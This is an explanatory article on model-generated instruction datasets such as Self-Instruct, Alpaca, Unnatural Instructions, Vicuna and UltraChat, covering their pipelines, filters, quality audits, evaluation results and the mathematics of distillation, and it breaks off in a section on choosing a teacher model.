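# Self-Instruct and model-generated instruction datasets for training AI assistants

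## What is an instruction dataset, and why let a model write it?

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests, each paired with a response that an assistant could give. Developers use these datasets to train a language model that only continues text to do what a user asks. People made the first ones. Researchers rephrased old test questions as instructions, and paid writers wrote example answers. Since late 2022, language models have written most of the public datasets, usually starting from a small set of human examples or a few written principles. This is cheap and fast, but it passes one model's habits and mistakes on to the next model trained on the data.

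### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Pretraining trains it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a request, it produces whatever would plausibly come next in a document containing that request, which often isn't an answer. For example, a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if continuing a list of quiz questions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

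*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. Given a question about the purpose of a list in some code, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped, though it answered the question in about half of its other attempts. Newer base models behave similarly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a small Ministral base model treating an instruction as text to complete.

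The missing ability is partly a matter of format. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a base model user who types "This is a 1000 word essay on..." instead of asking for an essay. Placing a few worked examples before the request also helps, but it leaves most of the gap between a base model and a trained assistant. Ouyang and colleagues trained the assistant InstructGPT from GPT-3, and human raters preferred its outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to those of GPT-3 with such examples 71% of the time.

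There is also evidence that something like a helpful character exists before any assistant training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two assistant models that corresponds to behaving as an assistant. Pushing the matching base models along this direction shifted their completions of phrases such as "My job is to" towards helpful human roles. However, recent base models may already have learned from assistants' text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out that the pretraining text of models such as Llama and Mistral includes other models' outputs.

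### Instruction data and supervised fine-tuning

Each example in an instruction dataset pairs an instruction, and sometimes an input, with a response. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) define a task as an instruction $I$ and one or more instances, each with an input $X$ and an output $Y$. A model $M$ should satisfy $M(I, X) = Y$. The boundary between instruction and input is not strict. "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input, but the same task could be split into the instruction "write an essay about the following topic" and the input "school safety". A response written as an example of what the assistant should say is called a demonstration.

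Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce the given responses word by word. Let $x$ be the instruction with any input, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of the response. The loss for that pair is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 1.02. Training adjusts the parameters to bring this number down, which means raising the probability of exactly this response to this instruction.

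The sum runs over response tokens only. The instruction tokens serve as context, but developers mask them, so the model isn't trained to predict what users type. Masking is common but not required, and *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes computing the loss on both parts as an option. Lambert notes that, apart from the mask and the data, the loss is the same as in pretraining. A template adds markers that show whose turn it is and where the response ends, and the model learns to stop because it is trained to predict the end marker. In an exercise Lambert offers, a base model with about a billion parameters starts out rambling and repeating the prompt. After a few hundred training steps on No Robots, a human-written dataset, it gives concise answers that end properly.

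The formula doesn't account for whether a response is true or useful. Training moves the model towards a wrong demonstration as readily as towards a right one, and includes no responses labelled as bad. The quality of the trained model therefore depends largely on who wrote the responses.

### The human route

The early instruction datasets reused large collections of test questions that natural-language processing researchers already had. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 public datasets covering translation, sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and other tasks, and wrote ten templates for each that state the task in plain words. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. They fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture, holding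 back whole types of task for testing. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. Models fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without instructions did substantially worse on unseen tasks.

Test questions of this kind are easy to grade automatically, but people mostly ask for other things. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI instead paid about 40 contractors to write demonstration responses for 12,725 training prompts. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of those prompts, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions and the project needed prompts to start with. These prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made several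 from one written instruction by attaching different examples to it. The demonstrations were short, and half of those for the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

In a second stage the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,207 prompts. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

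Even the first stage alone, training on demonstrations, did well compared with training on recycled test questions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on roughly a million examples from FLAN and another on a million from T0, a similar collection. Raters preferred these models to the one trained only on demonstrations in 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons. The demonstration-trained model had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same service as some of its training prompts, but it also used only about an eightieth of the data.

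Few others could repeat the exercise, partly because human judgement is expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. Their data also had little hard material, with only a tiny part in code or languages other than English. The dataset stayed private because the prompts came from customers. Wang and colleagues add that inventing tasks takes creativity, answering them takes expertise, and human writers tend to fall back on familiar kinds of task.

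### The shared loop

Model-written data removes much of the expense of human-written data and, when its makers publish it, the secrecy. Lambert judged in 2026 that it had largely replaced human-written instruction data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, while leading laboratories still valued human preference data highly. Datasets have also grown much larger. InstructGPT's demonstrations total roughly 0.6 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a model-written dataset from 2025 for training models to reason, has about 10 billion.

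Most methods share one loop. People write a small set of example tasks, called seed tasks. A program puts a few of them into a prompt, and a language model writes new instructions. The same model or another one writes a response to each. A rule or another model then filters the examples, and new instructions can be added to the pool used for the next round of prompts. Developers then fine-tune a model on the resulting dataset. Wang and colleagues began with 175 seed tasks and finished with 52,445 instructions.

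A base model that can't follow instructions can still write them. When the loop gives it a list of tasks, a likely continuation is another task. The same tendency to continue the text spoils its answers to instructions. Filtering the generated examples is difficult. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Large Language Models* that checking correctness requires a trusted reference, a rule or a judge, and that open-ended requests may have no reliable one.

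The five best-known methods differ mainly in who does the writing.

| Method | Who writes the instruction | Who writes the response | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | The base model | The same base model | Seed tasks |
| Alpaca-style distillation | A stronger model | The same stronger model | Seed tasks |
| Evol-Instruct | A stronger model, rewriting existing instructions | The stronger model | Starting instructions and directions for rewriting |
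| Instruction backtranslation | A model, working back from an existing text | Human authors of web pages | Seed pairs and a body of web text |
| Principle-driven self-alignment | The base model | The same base model, with principles in its prompt | A short list of principles, some worked examples and seed prompts |

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a different, usually stronger, teacher model. In self-generation, they train a model on data that it or its own base model produced. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, makes the same distinction and lists human annotation as the remaining source. Whether a dataset counts as self-generated or distilled depends on which model is trained on it. The 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 produced are self-generated data when developers use them to train GPT-3, and distillation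 data when they use them to train somebody else's model. People regularly confuse the two when discussing Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project, because it used Self-Instruct's method but took its text from a different model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

If a distilled model improves, it may have gained knowledge or skill from its teacher. A model trained on its own output has no separate teacher, so any improvement has to come from abilities it already had and from whatever the seed tasks, prompts and filter contribute.

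Distillation once meant, more narrowly, training a student model to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for every next token. Lambert connects this to SFT through a 2016 approximation by Kim and Rush. Matching the teacher over all possible responses would require a sum over too many texts to compute, so they replaced the sum with one high-probability response $\hat{y}$ from the teacher. The loss becomes $-\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss on a response written by the teacher.

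### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers on instruction data use "alignment" in two senses. In the title of Wang and colleagues' paper, aligning a model means getting it to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues use a broader sense, taken from earlier work by Askell and others, in which an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless. Such a model should assist with the user's task, avoid fabricating or misleading, and avoid causing harm.

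A model can improve in the first sense and get worse in the second. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when it was prompted to write toxic text. Following instructions can also make a model less truthful. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied with a paragraph of theories about the benefits. The contractors' priorities help explain such results, since they put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

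### Three ways to measure an assistant

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. It is easy to measure and repeatable, and it works best when answers are short and checkable. For longer answers, some benchmarks instead measure overlap with a reference text. ROUGE-L, for example, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side.

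In a human pairwise comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response beats the rival's, so 50% means parity. The rate is meaningful only for that rival and those prompts. It also depends on who is judging, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time and had to guess what the customers who wrote many of the prompts had wanted. Preferences don't always move with benchmark scores. For example, RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, while raters came to prefer its outputs.

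A judge model is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. According to Lambert, models became able to do this reliably with the GPT-4 class. Developers can use a judge to compute a win rate over thousands of prompts in an afternoon, which is why so much of the evidence on model-written data consists of win rates. A win rate also reflects the judge's own biases, which is a concern when the judge or a closely related model wrote the training data.

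## How can an untuned model write its own instruction data?

Self-Instruct gets instruction data from a base model by turning each step into a pattern to continue, so the model never has to behave like an assistant. Wang and colleagues, who published the method in December 2022, gave GPT-3 a list of tasks to extend. They then gave it several solved tasks followed by an unsolved one, and it continued the text with a solution. An ordinary program chose the examples, cut the text where an answer ended and threw out near-duplicates.

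### Extending a list of tasks

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one solved instance. Of these, 25 are classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers. The writers aimed for variety and did not work from existing datasets. Variety matters because GPT-3 imitates the examples it is shown, so including coding tasks, for instance, makes new coding tasks more likely.

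In each round the program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 generated earlier. The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists the eight instructions by number and ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, and the program stops it at Task 16, so each call yields up to seven new instructions. The program includes the two generated examples to add diversity, since otherwise every prompt would draw on the same 175 human-written tasks.

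### Writing the inputs and the answers

An instruction such as "sort the given list" can't be used for training until it has a list and a sorted version of it. GPT-3 writes these too, but the procedure differs for classification tasks, so the program first uses GPT-3 to identify them. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions, 12 of them classification tasks and 19 not, each followed by the question "Is it classification?" and a yes or no. The new instruction comes last, and the program takes GPT-3's next word as the answer.

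For tasks other than classification, the program uses the input-first approach. It gives GPT-3 several complete tasks, each with an instruction, an input if needed, and an output, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 then writes an input and the output for it. This order produced lopsided data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so the data contained few examples of errors.

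Wang and colleagues therefore used an output-first approach for classification, in which GPT-3 writes the possible labels and then an input to fit each one. A grammar task then gets at least one faulty sentence, provided GPT-3's sentence fits its label. The change reduced label imbalance, but the paper still lists producing balanced labels as a difficulty for the method.

The program also has to cut off each answer, because a base model tends to keep writing after it finishes one. Every solved example in these prompts begins with "Task:", so GPT-3 is likely to write "Task:" again once it has finished an answer. The program cuts the text at that word, or after 300 tokens if the word hasn't appeared by then.

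### The filter, worked by hand

The main filter uses ROUGE-L, the overlap measure that Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), designed for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. Take two texts $X$ and $Y$, with $m$ and $n$ words. Let $\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)$ be the length of their longest shared word sequence, gaps allowed. Dividing it by $m$ gives recall, $R$, and dividing it by $n$ gives precision, $P$. ROUGE-L combines the two, and with equal weights it is

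$$F = \frac{2RP}{R+P} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m+n}.$$

A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short story about the sea" and GPT-3 proposes "Write a short poem about the sea". Each has seven words, and six of them match in order, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86, and the filter rejects the new instruction. If the pool had instead contained "Translate this poem about the sea into French", the longest shared sequence would be the four words "poem about the sea". The two instructions have seven and eight words, so the score would be 8/15, or 0.53, and the new instruction would pass.

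The filter compares wording, not meaning, so it rejects some new tasks and admits some near-repeats. It treats the story and poem instructions as duplicates, though they ask for different things. "Compose a brief verse on the ocean" asks for much the same thing as the poem instruction, but it shares only "a" and "the" with it, so it scores 0.29 and would get through. Longer instructions must also differ in more words. Two seven-word instructions can both be kept if they differ in three words, while two 16-word instructions, about the average length in the dataset, must differ in five. A new task can therefore be rejected because it shares a long stock opening with an existing one.

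The remaining rules drop instructions that contain words such as "images" or "graphs", because GPT-3 can only handle text. They also drop duplicate instances and instances with the same input but different outputs. That last rule catches some contradictions, but nothing in the pipeline checks whether an answer is right.

### What GPT-3 produced

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, at a cost of about $600 in fees to OpenAI. Of the instructions, 11,584 are classification tasks. About 44% of the instances need no input, and the outputs average 19 words.

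More than half of the instructions have a ROUGE-L overlap below 0.3 with their nearest seed, so GPT-3 was doing more than lightly rewording the examples. But ROUGE-L, which the filter also uses, compares only wording, so it can't distinguish a new task from a thorough paraphrase. Wang and colleagues also looked at verbs and their objects, such as "write" and "story", and found that the 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, cover only 14% of the instructions.

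Quality was a different matter. One of the paper's authors checked 200 random instructions with one instance each:

| What the auditor checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The instruction describes a valid task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The output is a correct and acceptable response | 58% |
| All of these hold | 54% |

With a sample of 200, the last figure could be off by about seven points in either direction by chance. GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at carrying them out. In one example, the task is to identify which of several job candidates has the highest salary, but the input is only rows of unexplained numbers, and the answer is "Highest salary". In another, the answer to "What is your salary?" is a fragment of Python code. The auditor's standard wasn't especially strict. An explanation of how to tie shoelaces passed on every count, although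 one of its steps is to wrap the lace around the shoe several times.

### What training on the data achieved

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this data in two passes, which cost $338. They varied the prompt layout, for example by including or omitting the word "Input:", so that the model wouldn't depend on one format.

The first test was Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a large collection of language-processing tasks with human-written instructions. Its test set has 119 tasks, and ROUGE-L scores each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference answer. Plain GPT-3 scored 6.8. After training on data it had generated, it scored 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT-001, an early version of InstructGPT that OpenAI offered to customers.

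The 33-point gain is real, but much of it probably comes from learning to stop after the answer. If the reference answer is "positive" and a model writes "positive" followed by 19 more words, recall is 1, precision is 1/20, and the score is about 10 out of 100. Plain GPT-3 tended to run on like this, and the evaluation didn't cut its text at "Task:" as a program had during data generation. T5-LM, an untuned model with 11 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 25.7 on the same test, and it's hard to believe that GPT-3 was that much worse at the tasks themselves.

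Many SuperNI tasks are research exercises, so the second test used 252 new tasks closer to what people want from an assistant, such as writing emails, planning trips and fixing code. Some of the paper's authors wrote these tasks, and two of them rated the responses on four levels, from "valid and satisfying" to irrelevant or invalid. The raters saw the responses in random order without the models' names. If the top two levels count as acceptable, the self-trained GPT-3 came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001. It also clearly beat versions of GPT-3 trained on T0 or on SuperNI's own training tasks.

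Hiding the models' names protects against open favouritism, but the raters were judging their own method on tasks they had written. Their agreement on the four levels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed more, at 0.75, on whether a response was acceptable. The published scores come from one of the two raters, but the other's scores showed the same trends. The new tasks were also somewhat closer in wording to the seeds than SuperNI's were, with an average overlap of 0.34 against 0.21. The 5-point gap amounts to about 13 of the 252 tasks, so a different set could easily have shown no gap or one twice as large.

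Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes, starting with the 175 seeds. Ratings on the 252 tasks rose steadily until about 16,000 instructions, then almost levelled off. On SuperNI, the gains flattened after only hundreds of instructions. Once ratings had nearly levelled off, improving the outputs helped more than adding data. When a stronger model rewrote the outputs, the rating rose by another 10 points.

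### Why half-wrong data still helped

Wang and colleagues argue that faulty examples can still be useful for training because most are in the right format or partly correct. For example, a wrong answer to a sentiment question is still a single label, and a poor email still has a greeting and an ending. If the errors vary between examples but the format stays the same, training will reinforce the format more consistently than the errors.

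In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) found some experimental support for this by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on SuperNI's human-written tasks. Before training, 27% of its answers to classification questions were one of the allowed labels. Training on a single instance per task raised this to 97% and raised accuracy from about 13% to 43%. Guessing at random among the allowed labels gives 42.6% accuracy, so almost all of that early gain could come from learning the answer format. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

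Kung and Peng also put wrong worked examples into the training prompts. With up to 50 training instances per task, the resulting models did almost as well as models trained with correct examples. This is limited evidence about Self-Instruct's data, where the answers themselves are often wrong, because Kung and Peng's models still learned to reproduce correct answers. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it added noise to the instructions rather than the answers. It deliberately garbled between a quarter and all of the training instructions, and its results suggest that this may make models more robust to messy requests.

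Format is unlikely to be the full explanation. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, the Stanford model trained on data that a tuned model wrote using Self-Instruct's method. When they removed the task description from the prompt, Alpaca's score on tasks with free-form answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8. A model that had learned only a format wouldn't have lost so much. It is less clear where the ability to use task descriptions came from. GPT-3 could already solve many tasks when given examples, and half of its self-generated answers were right, so the training may have let it use existing skills without examples. None of these experiments shows that wrong answers are harmless, and the 10-point gain from better outputs suggests that they do some harm.

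### What the InstructGPT comparison leaves open

Wang and colleagues chose InstructGPT-001 because they took it to be a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, the closest match to their own set-up. But little is known about how OpenAI trained this model. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the InstructGPT models it sold used the same human feedback data as the published research, with a "similar but slightly different training method". The near-equal scores therefore may not mean that GPT-3's own data was nearly as good as OpenAI's human-written data.

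OpenAI later described InstructGPT-001's training more fully, and commenters discuss that description under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. One commenter reports that Jan Leike, an InstructGPT researcher, told them these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any. So InstructGPT-001 had itself learned partly from model-written text that people had filtered.

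The comparison can't isolate the effect of using model-written instead of human-written data, because the two models' training responses also differed in number, subject and how carefully anyone checked them. It does show that about $940 in fees and 175 seed tasks brought GPT-3 close to one of OpenAI's early commercial assistants on these two tests, a striking result for 2022. OpenAI's next two versions, InstructGPT-002 and 003, did considerably better on the 252 tasks.

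### Starting from a tuned generator

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) came out in the same month as Self-Instruct and took a similar approach, but it generated its data with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. The project is therefore a case of distillation, because it used that model's output to train T5 models.

The process needed only 15 human-written examples, taken from SuperNI's training set and split into five groups of three. Each prompt showed three examples and left space for a fourth, with separate fields for the instruction, the input and any constraints on the answer. The researchers sampled these new tasks quite freely to get variety. The model then answered each task in a separate step, always choosing the most likely next token for accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples. Having the model rephrase the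 instructions less formally expanded the set to 240,670.

An audit of 200 examples found 56.5% fully correct, barely above Self-Instruct's 54%. The audits had different judges and different tasks, so the similar scores don't show that tuning had no effect on quality. Some of the faulty examples were still informative. In one, the instruction referred to a list of countries and capitals, but the input was a clue about a capital on two continents, and the answer was Istanbul, Turkey. The auditors marked the example wrong because the input didn't match the instruction. The answer was also wrong, because Istanbul lies on two continents but isn't Turkey's capital.

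Honovich and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison than the one with InstructGPT. They trained the same 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 64,000 examples from SuperNI, which people had curated, and on 64,000 of the generated ones:

| Test | Human-curated, 64,000 | Model-written, 64,000 | Model-written with rephrasings, 240,670 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0's held-out tasks | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
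| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, as questions | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

BIG-bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, and LMentry tests basic language abilities. The human-curated data was clearly better only on SuperNI, its own benchmark. Rephrasing helped most on tests whose format was unlike SuperNI's and lowered the score on SuperNI, so variety in format seems to matter as well as variety in tasks. The generated data cost about two cents per example before rephrasing, compared with an estimated 50 cents or more for human annotation.

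Honovich and colleagues found that scores on SuperNI kept rising with the logarithm of the number of examples, up to 64,000, whereas Wang and colleagues saw an early plateau. The seeds may explain the difference. Honovich and colleagues took their seeds from SuperNI, so additional examples resembled the test. Wang and colleagues suspected that their own data was too unlike SuperNI for more of it to help.

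Honovich and colleagues tested how well an untuned model writes instruction data by generating three sets of 2,000 examples and training a T5 model on each. When text-davinci-002 wrote everything, the T5 model scored 48.7 on SuperNI's validation tasks. When untuned GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, it scored 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote the answers too, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3 often began with the correct answer but failed to stop there, and continued with repetition or unrelated text.

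In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 also wrote its own answers, yet the data worked, most likely because the prompts were different. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 the task and the word "Output:" with no solved examples, a format that suits a tuned model. Self-Instruct showed GPT-3 solved tasks and cut the text at the next "Task:". An untuned model can write usable answers, but it needs examples and a program to mark where each answer ends. Fine-tuning on the trimmed answers teaches the model to stop by itself.

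Wang and colleagues suspected that Self-Instruct works best with large models. In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) reran it on Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with the same seeds, the same mix of six human and two generated examples, and the same 0.7 cut-off. After training on up to 15,000 instructions, the models scored only 5.8 to 6.5 on SuperNI's 119 test tasks, about the same as GPT-3 before any training. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 31.5 on correcting grammar, where the reference answer is a whole sentence, but 1.7 on judging whether one statement follows from another, where it is a short label. Overlong answers would produce that pattern, so the low scores may be due more to models failing to stop after the answer than to their size. The set-ups differ too much for the scores to settle whether small models can use the method.

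Base models also have the advantage of writing more varied text. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B write posts for a set of 20 online newsgroups. In 500 posts, the base model covered 19 of the topics and the tuned model covered 14. The base model's school maths problems were also more varied, but its individual examples were generally of lower quality, and on a coding task it copied phrases from the prompt. A small model trained on 1,000 maths problems and solutions from the tuned model got 17.8% of a standard test right, compared with about 22% when the base model generated the training data. Having the tuned model correct the base model's drafts one by one raised the score to 29.8%.

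## What changes when a stronger model writes the answers?

Many of the answers that GPT-3 wrote for Self-Instruct were wrong, so Wang and colleagues also tried replacing them all with answers from InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model they could get. They gave it every instruction and input in the dataset, then fine-tuned GPT-3 again with the new answers. On the 252 new tasks, human ratings were 10 percentage points higher than with the original answers.

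This is an unusually well-controlled test of distillation because the prompts and the student model stayed the same. InstructGPT-003 was presumably right more often than GPT-3, but its answers would also have differed in length, tone and layout, and the ratings don't show which of these differences caused the gain. Better answers also couldn't fix the faulty inputs in the original data.

### Alpaca

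In March 2023, three months after Self-Instruct, a Stanford group had the stronger model write the instructions as well as the answers. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, describes an assistant trained on 52,000 examples from InstructGPT-003, which OpenAI sold as text-davinci-003. The group started from LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had recently released. Generating the data cost less than $500. The first training run took three hours on eight graphics processors, which would cost less than $100 to rent.

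The Stanford Alpaca group kept Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks but simplified the rest of the pipeline, and its code repository lists the changes. Because text-davinci-003 could follow written requirements, the new prompt stated what a good set of tasks should look like. Each call asked for 20 tasks with their inputs and outputs. The group no longer handled classification tasks separately, and it generated only one instance per instruction. These changes saved money but removed the output-first step that Wang and colleagues had added to keep the labels balanced.

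Alpaca's five student authors compared it blind with text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data, on Self-Instruct's user-oriented tasks. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised that such a small model did so well, and acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety.

The result is weaker evidence of parity than it looks. With 179 comparisons, chance could move Alpaca's win rate about seven points in either direction, so its true rate on such tasks might be between 43% and 58%. The test set has 252 tasks, and the group didn't report results for the other 73, which may have been ties. The tasks also suited Alpaca, because they resembled the seed tasks used to generate its training data more closely in wording than SuperNI's tasks did.

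Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, the model that wrote its training answers. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as the capital in 1974. It could also write fluent misinformation, and it produced toxic text and stereotypes. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's answers were short. The group later took its public demo offline, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

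### What the student is trained to match

Alpaca's short answers are what the SFT loss would lead one to expect. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the student's probability for the same response. Suppose developers draw prompts from a collection $D$ and sample the teacher's responses to them. With enough examples, the average loss approaches

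$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

For any response that the teacher can write, $-\log p_\theta = -\log q + \log (q / p_\theta)$. Averaging both parts over the teacher's responses splits the loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[H(q(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

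Here $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's responses, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined for each prompt as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence from teacher to student is zero when the student gives every response the same probability as the teacher, and positive otherwise. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimising this divergence on the prompts in $D$.

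This expression does not depend on whether the teacher's answers are correct. Suppose that a teacher, asked for Tanzania's capital, gives the correct answer, Dodoma, 70% of the time and Dar es Salaam 30% of the time. Before training, the student answers Dodoma 90% of the time and Dar es Salaam 10% of the time. The student's loss is 0.76, of which 0.61 is the teacher's entropy and 0.15 is the divergence. Training can remove only the 0.15, by moving the student to 70% and 30%. This lowers the loss but raises the student's error rate from 10% to 30%.

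Developers can change the student's target by sampling the teacher's answers differently. If the teacher always gives its most likely answer, the student in this example learns to say Dodoma every time, which is better than either model's original behaviour. But wherever the teacher's most likely answer is wrong, the student learns to give that wrong answer every time.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the teacher, because a prompt that never appears in $D$ adds nothing to the loss. Training can still change the student's behaviour on such prompts, since it uses the same parameters for every prompt, but $D$ has no examples of how the teacher would answer them. Alpaca's data consisted of single requests with single replies. Its teacher may have been good at revising an answer after a complaint, but the data contained no examples of this.

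A similar gap exists within each response. Writing $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the divergence for one prompt is a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Training compares the student with the teacher only on how they continue text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues its own text. If it makes an odd mistake in the second sentence, the response so far may be one that the teacher would hardly ever have written, and the student's training contains little about how to recover.

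Real training only approximates this account. The student trains on sampled text, never the teacher's probabilities, which is why *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes the responses as hard labels. This keeps costs down because the teacher writes the dataset only once, and developers can then train students of several sizes on it. However, with one response per prompt, a student can learn how varied the teacher's answers are only by generalising across similar prompts, and it may memorise particular responses if it passes over a small dataset repeatedly. A small student may also be unable to match its teacher, however long it trains.

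### Other teachers and other prompts

The projects that followed Alpaca changed the teacher model, the prompts or both. The simplest change was to keep Alpaca's prompts and replace the answers, as Wang and colleagues had done with their own data. *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to answer Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. Human raters judged the resulting LLaMA model more helpful than one trained on the original answers. Its training data still contained only the kinds of request that text-davinci-003 had generated.

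In March 2023, researchers from several US universities released Vicuna, a chat model they made by training LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to ShareGPT, a website for sharing them. These prompts reflect what people really ask, and many conversations have several turns, so the model could learn to handle follow-up questions. The researchers also didn't have to pay for the answers. However, they couldn't choose what the data covered, and people probably share unusually good or funny conversations more readily than ordinary ones.

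UltraChat, a 2023 dataset by Ding, Chen and colleagues, contains about 1.5 million multi-turn dialogues generated without human users. One copy of ChatGPT was told to behave like a person and played the user, while another copy replied. Developers can steer such data towards any topic and make as much as they can afford. However, because a model writes the follow-up questions, they may be more polite and better organised than what people type. The student model is then trained to match the teacher on prompts that users may seldom send.

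### Choosing a teacher

Companies have often assumed that the strongest available model makes the best teacher, because the student learns to copy it. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, to write training responses for a 3-billion-parameter assistant. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, using 20 teachers from seven model families, including GPT-4 and open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

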